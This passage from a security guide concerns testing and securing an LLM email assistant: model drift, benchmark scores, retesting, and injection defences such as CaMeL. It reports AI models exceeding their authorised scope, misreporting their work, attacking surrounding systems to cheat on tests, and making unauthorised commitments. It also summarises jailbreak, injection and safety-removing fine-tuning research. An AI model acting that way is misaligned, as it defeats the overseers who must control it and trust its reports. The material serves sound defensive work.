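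In late September 2026, OpenAI also held back the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, after testing whether it kept to its authorised scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

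GPT-6 Astra had done well in tests of the same kind of behaviour. OpenAI gave it some of the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took those opportunities in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These results do not prove that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, because in its explanation OpenAI compared the newer model only with what the company wanted.

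This makes decisions about behaviour hard for outsiders to check. Experts can debate whether Astra met the definition of Critical, but "not as good as we wanted" has no definition they can check. OpenAI has since made the process more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The company also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

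### How far is this a model-by-model method?

Both laboratories assess individual models, but they use a shared scale and often assess models in groups. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, rather than with every release, and expects to analyse similar models together. Between reports, it analyses a new public model's risks separately only if the model is significantly more capable than all those it has already analysed. This saves effort and is reasonable as long as similar models behave alike. They may not, as the long-running OpenAI model showed when its persistence led to failures that tests designed for earlier models had missed.

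The ratings are also coarse. The three GPT-5.6 models share theirs, although they differed widely on the injection benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card.

### The developer as judge

The companies that sell these models also decide whether they are safe enough to sell. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on a Risk Report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. They need approval from both bodies only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

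These people are under obvious commercial pressure. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra under much the same pressure, so its internal reviews can evidently stop a product. Outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI went ahead in closer cases.

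Anthropic's main answer is outside review. Under its policy, reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their disagreements. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. A buyer could apply these good standards to any outside test quoted in a system card. But Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, and requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and also leaves out important information. A model's ability to help invent a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger the requirement, although the trust can request a review at any time. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

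OpenAI relied on both internal and outside attempts to jailbreak Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Other testers provide some evidence on their own initiative. FAR.AI's results, for example, support the developers' claims about GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, at least for fixed attacks.

Laws have begun to put some outside pressure on laboratories. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company also wants developers to agree on common thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Part of its reasoning is that careful companies should not lose business to careless ones. Common thresholds would make ratings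 easier to compare, but would not by themselves change who assigns them.

### Public harm and a customer's losses

Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. Losing a contracts folder through the email assistant would be a serious problem for the person affected, but it falls far below any threshold in either policy. A model can therefore have every safeguard its rating requires and still be a poor choice for a public inbox.

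The safeguards can also create work for customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and some tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may prompt the user to review the action and continue. In the API, which the email assistant uses, the task stops, so the company would need to send the affected messages to the staff queue that handles refusals.

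Customers benefit more directly from the work on behaviour. An assistant that exceeds its authority or misreports its work, the two faults OpenAI cited for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, would harm the company that runs it long before it harmed the public. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic office settings, and more resistant to prompt injection. It also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, but these came from OpenAI's own staff using Codex, so the simulation did not cover tasks that arrive in email from strangers.

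## When does a model's profile stop being valid?

The invented profile of Model A includes an instruction to retest when the model version, prompt, tools or filters change. The company knows when it changes its own prompt and tools, but the provider can change the model or its filters without renaming the product. Attackers also keep inventing new methods, so a profile can become too optimistic even if the assistant hasn't changed.

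Researchers noticed early on that a model could change while its name stayed the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

### What can change behind a name

Developers usually make a new version by training the model further, and training that makes a model more useful can also make it easier to attack. Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer's agent that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Its resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71%, so it failed almost five times as often. Zang attributes this to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including those hidden in retrieved documents. This is a single case, and Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes testing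 software. However, GPT-4.1 also scored about 14 points below GPT-4o in F5's September 2025 security index. Upgrades can also improve security. In the January 2026 edition of the index, GPT-5.2 scored 11 points above GPT-5.1.

A provider can also replace a model without announcing it, often because the product name points to whichever dated version is current. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech whose original paper identified the model only as GPT-4. With three versions from the GPT-4 line, the method found 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. The two newer versions had a higher threshold for calling a post hateful, and one classed an insulting post as toxic rather than hateful. A similar shift could make the email assistant stop passing angry complaints to staff.

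Sometimes only the safeguards change. In June 2026, a US government order over a jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. According to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the model returned under the same name with a classifier that sends some security-related prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also affects some legitimate coding requests. A customer's profile of Fable 5 does not cover the replies that now come from Opus 4.8.

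Routing can also send a message to a much weaker model. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) tested eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 80.00 on the index, and the one with 2 billion scored 1.28. A company that sorted its incoming mail with the 2-billion version would be relying on a model with almost no resistance to attack.

Reasoning adds text that the model takes into account before it acts, which can make it more or less secure, as in Anthropic's tests. In October 2025, Grok 4 Fast scored 10 points higher with reasoning than without, and F5 concluded that reasoning offers meaningful security benefits. Grok 4.1 Fast also did better with reasoning in Cisco's multi-turn tests. But in June 2026, Grok 4.20 scored 9.18 with reasoning and 51.95 without, and F5 Labs' *Topic Bridge* (2026) concluded that a model that reasons more is easier to persuade.

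*Topic Bridge* supports this by noting that low-scoring models have a high "Cost of Safety", which it describes as the effort a model spends on staying within its guardrails. However, F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* defines the measure as a model's price relative to its security score. For both settings of Grok 4.20, multiplying the cost by the score gives the same result. A low score therefore automatically produces a high cost, so the observation adds no evidence about reasoning.

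Any change to the system prompt can alter what the model does, because the model predicts each token from text that includes the prompt. The size of the effect varies a great deal. The one-sentence reminder that Wu and colleagues added to coding tasks nearly doubled how often GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that was both working and secure. A defence described by F5 Labs adds text to the system prompt and to the end of the input, but it only cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 28% to 25%.

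**Fine-tuning.** A company can train a model further on its own examples, such as past replies to customers. This changes the same parameters that produce refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could undo its safety training, and that ordinary training data could weaken it by accident. Later work did the same to open-weight models, including BadLlama, cited by Zang, which removed the safety training of Llama 3 8B in about five minutes of standard fine-tuning for under $0.50. Even a company that trains only on old customer replies should treat the result as a new model and repeat all its tests.

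**Compression.** Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely. At four bits, for example, a parameter can take only 16 values before scaling. The rounding can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, or the reverse. In tests by Evertz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B revealed a secret key in 21% of attempts uncompressed, 10% at eight bits and 32% at two bits. A team therefore can't assume the uncompressed model is the most secure.

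The source of the compressed copy can matter even more. Two distributors' four-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B had widely different attack success rates, but their uncompressed copies had almost the same rate (18% and 19%). The difference at four bits probably comes from how each distributor compressed or configured its copies.

A hosting company makes similar choices about compression and software, and also sets default filters. For Google's Gemini models, Zang reports that some newer versions block nothing unless the customer sets a threshold, while others block content of medium risk and above. Defaults also differ between Google's own services. A company that moves the same model to another service should therefore compare the two services' settings before comparing the model's replies.

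### Grok in F5's index

F5's index is one of the few public records that follow many models month by month. F5 sells security products, and F5 Labs ends its introduction to the index by offering the company's attack-testing service, so F5 benefits if models look insecure or unstable. The index gives a model more credit if only a complex attack can break it, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of attacks failed.

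F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 26.99 in its June edition, 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August. Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 in the August edition, so it looks much worse than Grok 4.3 when compared with that month's score, but far better when compared with the July score.

The other models' scores help explain the jump. The table shows eight models with published scores in both months. The last column is each model's distance from 100 in August divided by its distance in July.

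| Model | July | August | August shortfall as a share of July's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 83.68 | 94.65 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.68 | 92.37 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81.13 | 93.18 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76.08 | 91.68 | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 | 47% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | 35% |

All eight models improved, including Nemotron-3 Ultra and GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download and keep unchanged. Grok 4.3 gained 54 points, but its shortfall shrank by about the same proportion as most of the others. F5 gives no reason, but the most likely explanation is that it changed its attacks, its scoring or the way it ran the models. The shared proportion cannot be an exact formula, because applying it backwards to Grok 4.5 would produce a July score below zero. Even so, the 54-point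 gain is not evidence that Grok 4.3 itself became safer.

Comparing the two Groks within the August edition is fairer, provided F5 Labs tested both in the same way. Grok 4.5 is probably the weaker model on this test, and FAR.AI's results are consistent with that, since Grok 4.5 was no harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.3 in four of five domains. But the 25-point gap may not be due to the version alone, because F5 Labs doesn't state the reasoning setting for either model, and the two settings of Grok 4.20 were 43 points apart in June.

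F5 doesn't always separate changes in the test from changes in the models. In June 2026, after adding a new attack to its test, F5 wrote that Anthropic's "builds softened slightly", because Claude Haiku 4.5's score had fallen from 98.32 to 93.63. A harder test is a simpler explanation than a change in the model, because Haiku's name in the index includes a fixed release date and scores fell across the top ten that month.

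The index also offers some evidence of silent updates, although it is weaker than it first appears. F5 Labs found that the scores of six dated Claude releases each changed by less than 2.5 points between February and May 2026, while GPT-5's score changed by 29.9 points and a Gemini 3 Pro preview's by 55.7. F5 attributes such large changes to updates under an unchanged name. But the Claude models scored near 100 and had little room to rise, so a change in the test could also explain some of the difference. For example, if a new test cut every model's shortfall from 100 by two thirds, a model at 98 would gain about one point and a model at 50 would gain 33.

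GPT-5 scored 81.98 in January, dropped to the 50s in February and returned to the 80s by April. An update that was later reversed could explain this, and so could a fault in the February test. F5's advice is reasonable in either case: a high score means more for a dated release with several months of results.

A table may be more recent than the test results in it. F5 says it updates its rankings every month, but Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 87.34 for resistance to agent attacks in all twelve editions from July 2025 to June 2026. Repeated tests with adaptive attackers would hardly ever produce the same score to two decimal places, so F5 most likely carried an old result forward. A buyer should ask when the test took place before copying a score into a profile.

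### Attackers learn

A good profile can come to overstate a model's security because attackers find methods that the original testers didn't have. In August 2025, F5 introduced a set of 10,000 attacks that AI agents had developed from a review of over 3,000 publications. Average scores fell by 12.5%, but the age of a profile mattered more for some models than for others. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, dropped from 64.26 to 58.33, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost less than a point.

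Many attackers also learn from one another. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks shared in online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked much better than technical tricks. According to the paper, communities often refine such methods weeks or months before they appear in formal tests, and new variants may appear within days of a fix. Because the study tested the attacks at a single point in time, it could not measure how quickly a particular model's resistance declines.

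Old attacks can become less useful as tests because developers learn to block them. In July 2025, F5 reported that Crescendo, a gradual jailbreak published in early 2024, was working less and less often, while two attacks F5 had developed itself still worked well. F5 suspects that developers were fixing publicised attacks without fixing the weaknesses behind them. A company that repeats only its original tests may therefore see its results steadily improve while its real risk stays the same.

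### A retesting routine

The company should first *pin* the model, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of "latest". Its one-page profile already records the version and settings. For a downloaded model, the company should also record the exact revision of the files and keep a copy, because the publisher may update the model without renaming it. Microsoft did this with Phi-3 Mini on a public platform, although it published the changes.

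Even if the company pins a model version, the provider can change the filters around it. The company can check for this with a small set of weekly tests. If a change affects 10% of cases, the chance that 50 different tests all miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), but that chance rises to 36% if the change affects only 2%. Weekly tests can therefore catch large changes with little effort, but the company needs its full test set to catch small ones.

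Each kind of change calls for a different amount of testing. The company could use these triggers:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | Everything, including new adaptive attacks |
| New host, compression, filter, reasoning setting or system prompt | The frozen and fresh test sets; adaptive attacks if the results get worse |
| New tool or permission | Every harmful action that the tool makes possible |
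| Unexplained change in the weekly checks | The frozen set, and a question to the provider |
| New kind of attack in published research or an incident report | Examples of that attack on the current version |
| Six months without any other trigger | The fresh set, and a short round of adaptive attacks |

The *frozen set* contains the same attacks and ordinary messages every time, so a change in the result should come from the assistant. The set needs some attacks that already work occasionally, because a slightly weaker version of the assistant could still resist all 300 fixed attacks that Model A resisted. The strongest adaptive attack, which worked in 20 of 50 runs, would be more likely to reveal a small change.

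The *fresh set* contains attacks written or published since the last test. The company should run it on both the old and new versions of the model. Otherwise, like F5's readers, it won't be able to tell whether the model or the attacks changed the score. The company can add the best fresh attacks to the frozen set if it runs the old and new editions of that set on the same model version, so that later results remain comparable.

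**Limits for regression.** Before testing an upgrade, the company should decide how much worse a result may get. If an outcome is unacceptable, such as a confidential file leaving the company, one new case should stop the upgrade until someone investigates. For tolerable failures, the company can set a numerical limit. Zang recommends comparing refusals, false alarms on harmless messages, and how often the model calls sensitive tools.

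Suppose the company will accept no more than 20 needless refusals in its 400 ordinary messages. Model A refused 12. A new version refuses 12 messages that the old one handled, but handles 4 that the old one refused, for a total of 20. If the versions were equally good, each of these 16 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance of at least 12 going the wrong way would be about 4%:

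P(X ≥ 12) = 2,517 / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.038.

The new version is within the limit, but it probably refuses more messages than the old one. The company can decide whether the new version's improvements are worth the extra work for staff. Comparing the versions message by message shows more than comparing their totals.

The new version should start by drafting replies to a small share of real mail, while the old version continues to send the actual replies. If problems appear later, the company should restore the entire earlier configuration, including the system prompt. A prompt tuned for the new version may not suit the old one, so changing only the model's name would create a third, untested combination.

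### When the old version disappears

Pinning postpones an upgrade, but a provider can stop offering the old version. The company should record any announced retirement date in the profile and test the replacement well before then, while it can still run the two versions side by side. It should also save the old version's complete test records, including which messages it handled correctly. If the provider plans to redirect requests to a successor automatically, the company should test the successor and switch to it before the redirect begins.

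If the replacement model exceeds its limits, the company can choose a different model, have the replacement draft replies for staff to send, or remove the tools involved in the failures. It shouldn't raise the limits just because the deadline is close.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a model can also become unavailable without a retirement period. The company therefore needs a fallback that it has already tested, such as a model from another provider or a queue of requests for staff to handle. An open-weight model makes this easier because, as F5 Labs points out, nobody can recall a copy once people have downloaded it, but the company then has to supply the filters itself.

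### Does this cost too much?

New models appear faster than a small company can study them. F5 Labs added 49 models to its tests between the May and August 2026 editions. A sceptic could reasonably argue that a careful profile will be out of date before anyone uses it, and that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

But the company only has to assess the version it uses and the few it might move to, and most of the repeat testing can run automatically. Model A's 300 fixed attacks and 400 ordinary messages would cost $70 at an assumed ten cents a run. Human testing costs far more. Two outside testers working for three days, at an assumed $1,500 a day each, would cost $9,000 per candidate. The company can afford the automated tests for every upgrade, but may have to save human testing for a change of model or a yearly review.

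Automated tests mostly find kinds of failure the company already knows about. The customer in Zang's example could have caught its problem with a frozen set that included hidden instructions in documents. The same set might have missed an attack like Rehberger's, in which each step looked harmless. A clean automated result is therefore a good reason to continue with an upgrade, but not to remove a control.

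Shared results can reduce the cost further. The Cloud Security Alliance is developing RiskRubric, a scheme in which several independent organisations score models by a common method. They must keep their raw test records, state which version of the method they used, disclose when they score their own products, and produce reasonably stable scores when they repeat a test. Stating the version would have helped with the July and August scores for Grok 4.3. Such public scores help rule out weak candidates, but they don't replace the company's own tests.

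Cost is a convincing reason not to run a full human assessment of every release, but a much weaker reason not to test the version a company runs. If the company upgrades and cannot pay for new adaptive attacks, it should stop relying on the old version's results. For example, if it let the assistant send routine replies without approval because of a good result, it should require approval again until someone has attacked the new version.

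## Should a design assume the model will fail, whatever its record?

Some security specialists would not give a model a permission because of its record. For example, they would not let a company's assistant send routine replies without approval because of a good test result. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an article from the security consultancy NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) advises teams to list the language model among the possible attackers. A team that follows this advice denies the model anything it would deny a hostile outsider, including access to the contracts folder.

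The other approach gives more weight to what testers know about the particular model. OpenClaw's advice on choosing a model is one example. The main arguments for it are that strict limits make a product less useful and do little about many everyday failures, and that a small team has to spend its time on its own model's weaknesses.

### The case for assuming failure

NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* argues that a model that reads several sources should get only the permissions one would give the least trusted of them, because an attacker who controls part of a model's input can often control its output. For the email assistant, that source is a stranger, so the company would treat every output as if a stranger had written it. This limit on trust extends to anything that reads the output. If a second model reads the assistant's summary of a hostile email, the company should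 trust that model no more than the first.

NCC Group compares the model to an overconfident intern. Training makes an intern harder to fool, but a sensible employer also keeps him away from the company's bank account. On this view, filters and guardrails are like web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website. They are worth having but should not be a team's main protection.

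NCC Group sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about those systems. However, neither article measures how often models fail, so the argument depends on reasoning instead. Later research supports two parts of that argument.

One reason to assume the model will fail is that a measured attack success rate covers only the attackers who have already tried. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rewrites an injection over six rounds, learning only whether each version worked. The PIGuard filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. The paper also reports that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) pushed success rates back above 90% against many published defences. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI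 Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that agents whose defences stopped at least 99.3% of injected instructions still fell for up to 50% of attacks that supplied false data instead. These results mostly concern defences added around a model, but new attacks by CAISI's red-teamers also largely overcame Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own resistance.

A design should also assume the model will fail because one successful attack can be enough to cause serious harm. Nobody can take back a leaked contract, and even a model that obeys only 0.2% of hostile messages will probably obey at least one in a year if it receives two a day. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking about an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody or something independent has to make a decision. Designers can limit that outcome by narrowing the agent's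 permissions, whereas a better test score leaves it unchanged.

OpenAI published this guide in August 2026, when it was already reporting very low attack rates for its own models. In the guide, OpenAI still tells customers that their controls must hold when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". The advice is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if customers trusted its models more.

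### Two abilities out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a simple design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these abilities:

- processing input that an outsider could have written
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule resembles the "lethal trifecta", but it also covers harmful changes that leak no data, such as deleting records.

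Meta's example is a personal email assistant, which could give up any one of the three. The company with the public inbox cannot restrict its assistant to trusted senders, because the assistant exists to answer strangers. If the assistant keeps its access to private data, a person has to check each reply, so the assistant only writes drafts. Without that access, it can answer questions about opening hours by itself, but it cannot tell a customer where her parcel is.

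In the parcel case, Meta's rule is cruder than the one David C cites, which gives a model the same privileges as the party whose text it reads. Under that rule, the assistant could look up a customer's order for her because she may see it herself. Under Meta's rule, the lookup gives the agent all three abilities, so the agent needs supervision. The company could still satisfy Meta's rule if ordinary code, which the email cannot influence, checks that the order belongs to the person asking.

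### A fixed list of actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build such limits into an agent. The patterns share one aim: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action. The simplest is the *action selector*, in which a model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions. In the email assistant it could work like this:

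1. A model without tools reads the email and chooses a request type, such as delivery date, copy of an invoice or return.
2. Ordinary code establishes who the customer is, for example through a login link, because anyone can put a false name in an email. NCC Group also recommends that the surrounding program supply identities and credentials, so that the model never does.
3. The code runs the one action that belongs to the chosen type, using only that customer's records.
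4. A second model may write the reply, but it sees only the request type and the result of the lookup. Removing the original message at this point is a pattern called *context minimisation*.
5. The code sends the reply to the customer's registered address.
6. Staff handle every message that fits none of the types.

A hostile email can now make the first model choose the wrong type, so that someone who wanted an invoice receives a delivery date. It cannot make the system open the contracts folder, because no action on the list does that. This holds for any model, as long as the code has no errors and the order records contain no text that outsiders wrote.

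This guarantee makes the system less flexible. A customer who asks whether a new part fits a machine she bought in 2019 will wait for a member of staff, even if the model could have found the answer. If most enquiries are like hers, the company will have built an expensive system that mostly sorts enquiries for staff to answer.

*Plan-then-execute* is a looser pattern for requests from a trusted person. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Before reading any outside data, the model commits to two steps, reading the calendar and then writing to the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can change what the boss reads.

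Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this pattern to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because untrusted data should rarely determine which actions it takes. That is reasonable for the assistant they describe, which takes requests from its owner. In a public inbox, however, the request comes from a stranger's email, which is itself untrusted data. A planner that never reads the email can plan only from the company's standing instructions, so the fixed list suits the inbox better.

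### Following the data with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows richer plans by having a model write a small program. *Can CaMeLs Talk* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and tests it on recent models.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to tell the customer with order 4417 the delivery date in the supplier's latest email. A *privileged* model receives this request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a program that fetches the email, gets the date from it and sends the date to the address in the order record. An interpreter runs the program and passes the email to a *quarantined* model, which extracts the date. The quarantined model has no tools and can only return text, which the privileged model never receives.

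The interpreter also records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks these records against the company's policies, which might forbid sending anything from the contracts folder to an outside address.

CaMeL's program stops outside text from adding new steps, and its policies restrict where data can go within the permitted steps. Neither ensures that the data is true, so a dishonest supplier can still give a false date. If the program contains branches, outside text may also influence which one runs.

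Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any data policies, so their results concern only the first kind of protection. They ran 949 attack cases, adapted from AgentDojo, on each of five models. In every case, a coordinating agent gave work to several specialised agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test could not show any benefit for that model.

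All the remaining successes came from how the agents passed work to one another. The coordinating agent copied outside text into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The paper proves that this weakness exists in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data. In such a system, some user request will make one agent's instructions depend on that data. The proof assumes only that users can ask for any tool's result and have it passed to another tool or agent.

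The researchers closed the gap by giving agents a separate channel for outside data, which the receiving planner cannot read. After that, no attack succeeded. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and one of the researchers helped create CaMeL, so a test by independent attackers would be more convincing. The interpreter also has a known flaw: it can treat a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined that value. Code can enforce a limit without relying on the model's judgement, but only if the code is correct.

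The same gap can open in an email assistant split into a reader and a sender, if the reader's summary becomes the sender's instruction.

### The price of separation

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, including CaMeL, against their rewriting attacker. The totals below combine their results for banking, Slack and travel, and cover 57 ordinary tasks and 389 attack cases for each model.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
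|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% or less |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL gave the best protection of the ten defences but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. A team using Gemini 2.5 Flash might accept that loss, since about a third of attacks succeeded without a defence. With Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented five successful attacks out of 389, and the model completed 17 fewer of the 57 ordinary tasks. A team that ignored this difference between the models would lose a similar amount of usefulness on Haiku 4.5 for a much smaller gain in protection.

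This is the best numerical argument for consulting the profile, but the 1.8% comes from an attacker with six rounds of rewriting, and a patient person would probably do better against the undefended Haiku. Better wording alone should help an attacker much less against CaMeL if the team has set CaMeL's policies correctly.

The lost tasks were also unevenly spread. Haiku 4.5 completed 20 of the 21 Slack tasks without CaMeL and 5 with it, but 11 of the 20 travel tasks either way. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures in their own tests to planning before seeing the data. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't call another tool when a document shows that it needs one.

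Some of this lost usefulness is hard to separate from the vulnerability, because a design that stops outside content from choosing the agent's actions removes a useful feature that attackers exploit. One of the Slack tasks asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that it has to fetch from a web page, so whoever can edit the page can give the agent instructions. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. An assistant told to deal with whatever arrives in the inbox is doing the riskier kind of task.

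The performance lost to strict separation also depends on the model. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by an average of 13.4 percentage points, and those of the three weaker models by an average of about 27. So even a team committed to strict separation needs part of a profile, because it has to know whether its model can write good plans.

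Newer designs may reduce task completion less. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. On a set of more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% with ROPE and 46.7% without it, while the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. These figures come from Ma and colleagues, several of whom developed ROPE, so they need independent confirmation. Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls that the user's request seems to require, reduced task completion by at most 7 points on the first set of tasks, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 6.7% of the open-ended set with it.

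A control can lose all its benefit when it is moved to another environment. *INFUSE* adapted the main ideas of CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success, and the Progent version cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with usable data. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which left out much of the original CaMeL. One likely reason for the poor results is that a single permitted command can do many different things, so a rule about commands restricts an attacker less than a rule about sending email.

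### Failures within the permitted actions

OpenAI gives an example with no attacker. A company lets an agent pay invoices, and the agent finds that a subscription it needs for this work is about to lapse. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is within the limit, so the agent renews the contract. The payment passes every technical check, but nobody authorized the agent to make a new commitment.

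The company should add a rule that renewals need approval. But someone has to think of each such rule, and a model's record of exceeding its instructions is a good guide to how often it will do something no rule covers. Similarly, the coding agents that Wu and colleagues tested stayed within their permissions but still wrote insecure code in most tasks.

Separation can even make some mistakes harder to catch. In several runs that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for something similar. The coordinating program continued as normal because the planner had finished before the data arrived.

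For the email assistant, the boundary between code and model might look like this:

| Failure | What code can ensure | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A contract reaches an outsider | The assistant has no access to the folder | Nothing, while that restriction works |
| One customer sees another's order | The lookup returns only the verified customer's records | Nothing, while identity checks work |
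| A reply promises a refund | The assistant cannot pay one | Whether the reply makes the promise |
| An enquiry closes without an answer | It stays open until a reply has gone out | Whether the reply answers the question |
| A customer gets bad advice | The reply includes a link to the official instructions | Whether the advice itself is right |

The company may see the last three failures most often. The invented Model A wrongly marked 2% of ordinary messages as done, which at a hundred messages a day affects two customers a day, or about 730 a year. Code can find the messages that received no reply, but it cannot reliably recognise a polite reply that misses the question. To catch those replies, the company needs a better model or people who read a sample.

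The argument about limited effort is weaker. Removing the assistant's access to the contracts folder might take a few minutes, and the company does not need a profile to see that this is worthwhile. A full CaMeL design requires a precise description of what every tool returns, a set of data policies and much more testing. A profile helps the company decide whether to spend money on a control like that, but waiting for the profile is a poor reason to postpone a simple control.

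### Does a good score breed neglect?

The evidence that good scores make teams careless is mostly anecdotal. Cat Wu of Anthropic spoke confidently about Claude Code's auto mode before Rehberger's attack, but her remark does not show that anyone removed a security control.

A resistant model can also hide a broken control. The fixed attacks that Ma and colleagues used succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any added defence would have looked nearly perfect. If the company tests a new approval step with a model this resistant, it may see no leaks even if the step does nothing. It will discover the fault when it changes to a weaker model or faces a better attacker.

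A company can test its security without the model by replacing it with a short program that requests each forbidden action in turn, such as opening a contract, sending a file to an outside address, or looking up another customer's order. Every request should fail. The testers don't need to be skilled at writing attacks, and upgrading the model cannot affect the result. If a request succeeds, the company has been relying on the model's good behaviour without knowing it.

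Hard limits can also make people careless. Meta warns that following its rule does not finish the work of securing a system, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. A company that believes its design is safe whatever the model does may stop checking the quality of the model's replies.

### When can a record earn a permission?

The two positions are compatible for much of the design. nccdavid's factory example uses both. A model monitors for danger and can stop production, while simple checks stop production whenever known dangerous conditions occur, whatever the model's output. Engineers then adjust the model until it raises an acceptable number of false alarms, which requires measuring that particular model.

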